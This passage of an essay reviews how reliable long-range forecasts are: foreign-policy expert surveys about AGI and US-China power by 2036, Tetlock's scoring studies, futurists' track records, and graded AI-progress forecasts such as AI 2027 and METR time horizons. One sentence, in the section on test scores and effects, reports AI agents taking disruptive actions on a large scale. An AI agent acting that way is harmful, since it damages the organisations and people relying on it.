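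The summary also reports that 64% of respondents think poorer countries won't benefit much from AI unless developers fundamentally change how they build it. The questionnaire did not include that answer. The closest option was that AI becomes available at low cost, which could happen through ordinary price cuts.

### A world without a dominant power

The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and professional forecasters in November and December 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). Of these, 231 were US citizens, and the rest came from 71 other countries. About three quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50.

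*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7% of the experts surveyed expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4% expected China to be. About nine in ten expected the two to compete, either as leaders of rival blocs or in a world with several centres of power. Nearly three quarters thought the United States would have the strongest military. In technological innovation, 47% expected the United States to lead and 44% expected China to.

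In economic power, 58% of respondents expected China to lead and 33% the United States. Two Atlantic Council economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, think the majority is very likely wrong. They calculate that, at market exchange rates, China would not overtake the United States until 2041 if 2025 growth rates continued. China's economy is $20.7 trillion in 2026 and the US economy is $31.8 trillion, so China would have to grow about 4.4 percentage points a year faster, measured in dollars, to catch up by 2036. At purchasing power parity, though, China is already well ahead. Respondents could have used either measure to interpret "top economic power", so their answers are little guide to how much growth they expected.

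AI had surprisingly little influence on these answers. Most respondents (58%) expected that by 2036 there would be AGI, which the Atlantic Council defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". Only 11% expected either country to dominate, so at least 47% must have expected AGI but no dominant power. Some of them may have thought AGI would come too late to matter by 2036, and others may have assumed that both powers would have it.

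They were also fairly relaxed about AI in general. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that they expected AI to kill people on battlefields without a human deciding to, yet 56% thought AI's overall effect on world affairs would be positive. Only 14% named job losses and disruption from new technology as the biggest threat to prosperity, while 30% named war between major powers.

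They did expect a lot of change for other reasons. Seven in ten thought China would try to take Taiwan by force, and more than 40% expected another world war. Most expected the United Nations (71%) and the World Trade Organization (65%) to lose influence. If the institutions of the 1940s are much weaker in 2036, that won't be good evidence that AI weakened them, because many experts expected it anyway.

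### What the percentages mean

A figure such as 58% for AGI is the share of respondents who expected it, not a probability. If all 447 respondents had thought AGI had a 55% chance of arriving by 2036, and each had picked the likelier answer, the survey would have shown 100%; if they had all put the chance at 45%, it would have shown zero. We can infer at most that the median respondent thought AGI was at least as likely as not.

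Slider scores are even harder to interpret. A score of 30 on the Council on Foreign Relations' scale could mean a fairly concentrated world, or a 70% chance of a very concentrated one. Averaging the scores would make them harder still to interpret, because the average would probably fall near the middle, where only a tenth of respondents put their answers.

Nobody can score most of these forecasts, because there's no agreed test of whether governance is "coherent" or a country "dominant". Respondents therefore risked little by answering quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations told them its questionnaire would take 10 to 12 minutes, while the economists and other experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed about growth spent an average of eight hours on theirs.

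Some results are unstable, perhaps partly because respondents answer quickly. The share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who expected no use of nuclear weapons in the next decade rose from 52% to 78% in one year. Reduced fear of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine probably explains part of the change, but the danger over a whole decade is unlikely to have fallen by half.

The surveys are better evidence of what the foreign-policy community believes than of what will happen. Those beliefs still matter because its members advise governments. If most of them expect a war over Taiwan and no binding rules on AI, the governments they advise are more likely to prepare for both.

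### Comparison with AI forecasters

Foreign-policy experts expect AGI sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does. The median strategist gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2036, while the panel's forecasts implied about a 20% chance by 2039. Security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were more confident still, with 63% expecting AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. These dates are closer to those of the AI Futures Project. But the panel had to consider running costs and whether the system would be on sale, and the strategists did not, so their earlier dates are weak evidence against the panel's.

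The Atlantic Council's own technology specialists also disagree. Emerson Brooking expects progress to reach "something that feels like a ceiling" soon, while Graham Brookie thinks AGI is highly likely.

The clearest disagreement about AI is over whether the leading developer will stay ahead. Roughly half of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents expected 2035 to be closer to a world with dozens of frontier developers. That outcome is almost impossible if an intelligence explosion lets the leading developer extend its lead. Evidence about AI could settle the disagreement, for example by showing whether the gap between the best models and the rest widens as AI does more of the research.

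Even if everyone agreed about the technology, they would still disagree about the politics. A decisive strategic advantage also depends on whether the leader would use its lead in time, and the strategists' answers suggest that most of them expect its rivals to remain powerful. Their knowledge is more relevant to this question than to when AGI will arrive. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have predicted technical progress much better than political events, and that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

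In May and June 2026, the median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June didn't count, because the public already had access to them. These forecasts are compatible with the weak common rules that foreign-policy experts expect, since one government can restrict a model without a treaty.

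A serious AI accident might persuade governments to agree on common rules, but the panel's estimates imply that one probably won't happen by 2035. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and an even chance that it would happen by 2035 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035.

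A war over Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the political event that could affect AI forecasts most, but forecasts that assume no major disruption leave it out. For example, if a forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 without such a war and 25% with one, a 30% chance of war would make the overall forecast 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%. A war could affect the balance of power more than the date AGI arrives. In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, 53% of respondents thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, and the same share thought it would make common rules even less likely.

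## How accurate ten- and twenty-five-year political forecasts have been

Nobody can score the foreign-policy experts' predictions for 2035 yet, so the best guide to their reliability is how similar forecasts turned out in the past. Researchers have scored many political forecasts about the next few years but very few about the next 25. The only careful test of 25-year forecasts involved fewer than 50 people.

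### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question it is

$$(f-x)^2$$

where f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event didn't happen, the score is 0.81. Lower is better, and a person who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Researchers average the scores over many questions. Nobody can expect to do better by stating a probability they don't believe, so the rule rewards honesty.

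A good forecaster should be well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. If it rains on 12% of days, a person who says "12%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Useful forecasts also have to discriminate, by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

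The forecaster who said 12% would score 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11, which looks excellent next to 0.25. Rare events make everyone's scores look good, so it is important to compare a score with what someone would get by repeating the base rate or predicting no change.

### One to five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the mid-1980s and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to WNYC Studios. The experts typically chose among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

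The average expert barely beat a strategy of giving all three answers the same probability. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert also did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. They were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

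Experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates on the same kind of question, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a detailed summary of the book. The common conclusion from the book that experts know nothing therefore goes too far. The economist Bryan Caplan also objected that Tetlock left out easy questions, so experts got no credit for knowing, for example, that an economy wouldn't grow by a million per cent. His objection to the comparison with chance is fair, but it is weaker against the comparison with the simple rule, which was tested on the same hard questions.

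The better forecasters differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they changed their minds about 59% as much as they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. There are hedgehogs on both sides of the argument about AI, since some people base their whole forecast on self-improving software and others base theirs on how slowly electricity spread.

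But foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios, which matters for anyone who reads scenarios about AI. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. After he had them consider many detailed ways in which it might or might not happen, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes. Each story seemed plausible once they had imagined it. Multiplying many stages together leads to the opposite error.

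Tetlock said in Edge (2015) that it is very hard to do much better than chance on questions five years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked the figures in Tetlock's book and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years, but less than he had expected from this claim. Superforecasters identified in Tetlock's later tournaments were about as accurate 400 days ahead as other participants were 80 days ahead. Most questions in those tournaments covered only one to six months, though, so the results are weak evidence of how well superforecasters can predict 2050.

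### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, once the last answers were known in 2022.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would change. Tetlock counted 15 people as specialists on nuclear weapons and nine as specialists on borders because they had worked professionally on those topics. The rest were well-educated generalists.

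The table shows their average Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, specialists on nuclear weapons had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for generalists. On borders, specialists had no advantage, with 0.097 against 0.092. Errors about borders also grew 2.5 times as fast as those about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. The base-rate rows use frequencies that researchers calculated afterwards, which no forecaster could have known at the time. Even so, the nuclear specialists had half the error of the base rate at 25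 years, while forecasters on borders beat it only narrowly.

The specialists did well partly because they knew which countries to worry about. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71–75% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. Generalists gave them a 51–54% chance. Specialists also worried less about Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which has become a nuclear power. Both groups gave Iran around a 50% chance.

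Etel Solingen suggests a plausible explanation, that generalists relied too much on a single theory, in which a country with nuclear-armed enemies will build a bomb if it can. Specialists also considered sanctions, alliances and domestic politics. In their reply to Solingen and two other commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues note that in 1963 President Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear states. There were nine in 2023.

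Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, argues that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a nuclear bomb requires certain materials, skills and political decisions. Borders change for too many different reasons, and few people can know the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well. Forecasts of border changes still did better than chance. Given one change that happened within 25 years and one that didn't, there was about a 75% chance that a forecast rated the one that happened as more likely, down from 86% at five years. For specialists on nuclear weapons, the figure fell only from 98% to 97%.

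Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. This is a reason to prefer a survey to a single forecaster, even when the respondents disagree widely.

### How far to trust the test

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The long-range questions were secondary to the main project, participants spent about a minute on each country, and only four of the 13 people in the 1988 group were specialists.

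The small number of events is a bigger problem than the small number of forecasters. The nuclear result depends on three countries, and two of them, India and Pakistan, tested weapons in the same month. The statistical tests treat each country and period as a separate case, which makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is.

Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and had to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and someone who thought an event had a 4% chance gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. This has little effect on Brier scores, but the study can't measure whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 4% one, a difference that matters a great deal for catastrophes.

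The researchers also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. In their words, they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study therefore shows that some political forecasts can be useful 25 years ahead, but it can't show how many.

### How a yearly risk adds up

If an event has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

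$$1-(1-p)^{T}$$

A risk of 1% a year comes to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Adding up the yearly risks gives 25% over 25 years, which is close, but 100% over a century, which is far too high. Many people make the opposite mistake and raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer.

In forecasts of nuclear war made in 1997, specialists' answers for different periods fit a constant risk more closely than generalists' did. On average, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. A constant risk at that level would mean 12% over 25 years and 40% over a century, and their averages were 11% and 40%. Generalists averaged 13% for ten years, which would imply 29% and 75%, but their averages for the longer periods were 18% and 42%. These are averages of people who disagreed, so the specialists' close match is probably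 partly luck.

The formula overstates the risk over many years if people use an average yearly risk because they don't know the true one. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Using the average of 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance over a century, but the correct figure is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. Over 25 years the difference is small, with the formula giving 22% and the correct figure being 20%.

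Errors are much larger when the risk changes over time. Suppose the chance that AI upends the world order is 0.2% a year for five years, then 2% a year for the next 20 because AI has taken over most research. The total chance over 25 years is 34%, but projecting the rate from the first five years forward would give 5%. These rates are invented, but the usual arguments for an AI-driven upheaval all imply that the risk will rise, so a low risk today is weak evidence of a low risk over a generation.

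### Why a sudden change is harder to predict

Forecasters in 1997 could study decades of attempts to build nuclear weapons, both successful and abandoned. Nobody has seen a country gain power by using AI to automate research, so there is no base rate for that. Forecasters can still reason from how fast countries have risen in the past, but people who expect upheaval argue that AI would break those patterns.

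A sudden event can also change which forecasters look more accurate. The specialists scored better than the generalists on nuclear war because they thought it less likely and it didn't happen. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that experts' scores will suffer in this way whenever they dismiss a risk that others take seriously and the event then occurs. Forecasters who did well in calm decades may even be more vulnerable to such a reversal, because they were good at projecting steady risks.

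Forecasts of such risks are especially hard to score because history happens only once. Even if the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of going 25 years without one. The absence of one from 1997 to 2022 is therefore only weak evidence that the specialists were right to worry less.

People can sometimes see pressure building without knowing what it will cause. In 1919 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that the peace treaty with Germany would have terrible consequences, and many people consider the warning prophetic. But he couldn't have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or other governments' decision to appease it. Someone might similarly be right that AI will strain the balance of power and still have little idea which states will gain.

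### The record of past futurists

Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for older long-range forecasts to score but learned little from most of them. Many were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and researchers rarely had a simple baseline for comparison. Even the people who wrote and funded the most famous studies apparently never went back to check them, so forecasters had little reason to try hard to be accurate.

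His colleague Holden Karnofsky tried a simpler approach. He hired the firm Arb Research to mark predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. They were famous for their stories, so he hadn't selected them for having been right. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the unclear ones |
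|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks the overall record is respectable for writers who put little effort into forecasting. He was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want long-range forecasts to look usable.

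The figures depend heavily on who marks the predictions. If the unclear predictions count as wrong, the combined share of correct ones falls from 44% to 37%. *dan luu on futurist predictions* replies to a much harsher assessment of futurists and judges track records quite differently. Some of the marking also seems too strict. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in 50 years, and Arb marked this wrong, although the first person reached space 12 years later. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model mark some of Asimov's predictions again, and it agreed with the human marks on only seven out of ten.

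Other futurists have been less accurate over longer periods. Karnofsky reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were right about as often as wrong for 2009, but wrong almost three times as often as right for 2019. Kurzweil mostly expected change to come faster than it did.

The share of predictions that came true is also hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecaster was. A later assessment found that about 45% of the technology forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* were accurate. If they had given each forecast a 45% chance, their Brier score (lower is better) would have been about 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. If they were 90% sure of each, as Muehlhauser thinks they were, it would have been 0.45. Karnofsky replies that people can make interesting predictions and be overconfident about them. That seems right,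 and it suggests treating bold long-range predictions as possibilities worth planning for, but with less confidence than the forecasters had.

### How much confidence this record permits

A 25-year forecast deserves moderate confidence if it concerns something that changes slowly for reasons specialists understand. Events that the nuclear specialists gave more than a 50% chance happened 77% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rankings of countries by output may be similarly predictable, though they didn't test this. A forecast that the United States and China will still have the two largest economies in 2050 probably deserves moderate confidence, unless AI makes growth far less steady.

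An AI-driven upheaval is at least as hard to forecast as a border change, because it has many possible causes and no precedent. When people gave a border change less than a 50% chance, it happened about 9% of the time. Experts who were 90% sure about events only a few years away were wrong about 30% of the time. These figures are rough guides to a different kind of event, but they suggest that anyone who puts the chance of upheaval by 2050 below about 5% or above about 80% is claiming more foresight than political forecasters have demonstrated. This applies whether they are sure that AI will spread slowly or sure that it won't.

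A forecaster's past record is little help in judging political forecasts ten to twenty-five years ahead. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run. Superforecasters have the better record on short-term political questions and specialists know more about the technology, but neither group has a record of predicting, twenty-five years ahead, events like an AI-driven change in the world order.

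## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Many forecasts about AI are easier to check than forecasts about world politics, because they concern test scores or products and their dates have already passed. In the best-known mistakes from before about 2020, people expected advances in AI too soon. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Predictions that came too early

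In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't do most physical jobs. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Simon was right, however, to expect that people in 1985 would have much the same range of occupations as before, though he had expected this even with far more capable machines.

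Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which follows such predictions, lists an August 2026 article that found AI had changed radiologists' jobs without eliminating them. Hinton was more accurate about reading scans, which AI now does very well in many cases. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

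Self-driving cars, too, arrived later than forecast. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that the public would be able to use them within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. By then the technology worked in a few cities, but expanding to each new city took testing, permits and more cars. The median expert on the institute's panel expects 7.3% of trips in 2027, which would require the share to triple each year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, expects the share only to double each year, reaching 2.2%.

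In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third, whatever year they were made, put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. The review became known for concluding that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but Armstrong and Sotala later agreed that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The review is therefore poor evidence that experts have no special knowledge of AI.

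It can be reasonable to keep saying that AI is 20 years away. Someone who gives it a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing new, will always have a median forecast 20 years ahead. They would put the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 60 years at 0.5³, or 12.5%. The long wait after 1965 would be somewhat surprising to them but wouldn't show that they were badly wrong, whereas Simon was wrong to be so confident.

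Lists of failed predictions also tend to leave out those that were too pessimistic, because people remember broken promises better than excessive caution. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but a computer did so 19 years later.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, also included questions about the near future. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

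| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more. The experts gave each of the four results a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on whether language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. It's safer to treat them as roughly one result, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

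The experts may also have done better on AI partly because specialists are optimistic about their own technology. In the same tournament, climate experts overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000.

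Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend algorithm. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. An algorithm that predicts more of the same will do well on such questions until something changes suddenly.

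The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 2025 questions and how worried they were about the year 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore did not reveal whose long-term views to trust, as the institute had hoped it would.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The panel's own report on the survey, LEAP (2025), gives median estimates of about 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 months after the survey closed.

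The proof doesn't make 60% a bad forecast for 2040. The experts were wrong mainly about timing, since a straight line between their median forecasts for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038.

But the error is smaller than it looks, because the question depends on the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. As Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute, Clay requires a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem Clay has recognised as solved. So even someone who knew that AI would find a proof in late 2026 should have put the chance of an official solution by the end of 2027 close to zero. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, Clay could accept it in 2029 at the earliest. The experts' medians imply a roughly 17% chance of an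 official solution by the end of that year, so they were surprised, but not extremely.

The question is still officially open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) welcomes the verified proof as historic but predicts that understanding it will be arduous. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). At least three of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. They seem likely to, because Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof wouldn't count for a stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently. The median forecast of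 the 17 people who answered it was December 2035.

Mayland had put the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, well above the panel's estimates, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The panel may have discounted such statements too heavily. In September 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) reported that another of the problems had "apparently been settled", though it did not mention whether AI was responsible. Hassabis's timing now looks good. Musk's timing on robotaxis was very poor, but robotaxis, unlike proofs, need permits and factories.

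### The time horizon

In spring 2026, AI progress nearly matched the panel's end-of-year forecasts within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's 80% time horizon for the leading model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

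The forecasters seem to have extrapolated from the wrong period. They predicted that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months, the average rate from 2019 to 2025. At the more recent rate of doubling about every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of December.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If Naam's rough estimate of six to nine hours for recent models is right, the best ones reached eight hours in autumn 2026.

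### The scoring of AI 2027

Forecasters who expect very fast progress have made the opposite error, overestimating its pace. *AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for Lifland and Kokotajlo to grade their own scenario in February 2026. They compared actual progress on each measure with the progress predicted by that date, so 100% means that progress was on schedule and 50% that it was half as fast. The overall score was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July after a preliminary look at newer data.

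In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

Some of the individual results were:

- On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
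- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, while the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.

The overall score depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but they thought this was a worse guide because seven of the 15 concern computing power. One measure, METR's 80% horizon, has two very different scores. It was growing 4% faster than in a typical run of Lifland and Kokotajlo's 2025 model but a third slower than in the graph they had published, which contained an error. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low score for how much AI helps researchers came mostly from a lower estimate of the starting level, and less from slow progress since.

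The test was also easy in one respect, because the scenario came out in April 2025 and its predictions for the middle of that year were made only a few months ahead.

By contrast, METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that this is about five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. It had less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive model.

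A good model will sometimes be surprised by a 4% event. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought that if it was wrong, the chance of such an acceleration was 40%. After METR's report, the probability that the model was right should fall to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 47\%$$

That is a large loss of confidence from one observation. However, the calculation assumes that METR's estimate is correct, and a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Other indicators are still behind the scenario. In a typical run of the 2025 model, the 80% horizon was about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the best models now have a horizon between eight and 27 hours, they are nine to sixteen months behind at the recent pace. Either AI can speed up research with a shorter horizon than Lifland and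 Kokotajlo expected, or METR's figure for the acceleration is too high.

### Test scores and effects on the world

The 421 volunteers who made predictions for 2025 did quite well on test scores and worse on almost everything else. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| | Late 2024 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
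| SWE-Bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters started from a revenue figure that was already out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion. This growth surprised even a group in which half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

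Revenue of $30 billion is only about 0.025% of world output, so we can learn little from this error about forecasts of economic growth. But it is evidence against the idea that people always overestimate how quickly customers will adopt AI. Replacing workers with AI has been harder than selling it to them. AI Forecast Ledger lists a report that Meta dropped a plan to reorganise around AI agents, which included cutting some teams by 60%. The report also describes agents taking disruptive actions on a large scale.

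There are far fewer political forecasts to check. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI that many people now consider remarkably good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, lists some of his errors. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen.

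*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. It finds three on track, four still undecided and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade. That error matters because Aschenbrenner's argument about the balance of power depends on the leader keeping its technology from rivals, and Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake about the gap between American companies. Two errors aren't much evidence, and both forecasts were graded before METR found that Anthropic had sped up. But the errors suggest that people who forecast the pace of AI fairly well can still overestimate how far the leader will get ahead.

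A good record of forecasting test scores is therefore only limited evidence that someone can forecast changes in the world order. It shows that the forecaster understands the technology, which matters most for the early links in the chain. Hardly any forecasts about the later links can be checked yet.

### Learning or poor calibration

Many AI forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. That isn't a fault in itself, because a forecaster who ignored the news would do worse. The direction of the changes is more revealing. If a forecaster uses all the available information well, the next forecast should on average equal the present one:

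$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = p_{\text{now}}$$

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it today. A long series of changes in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly.

It is also possible to react too much. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p₀, the squared changes up to the day the answer is known should add up on average to

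$$p_0(1-p_0)$$

If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally until the answer is known, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.25 on average, the equivalent of 25 changes of ten percentage points. Someone who moved by 20 points every month for two years would reach 0.96, almost four times as much, and most of those changes would be responses to noise.

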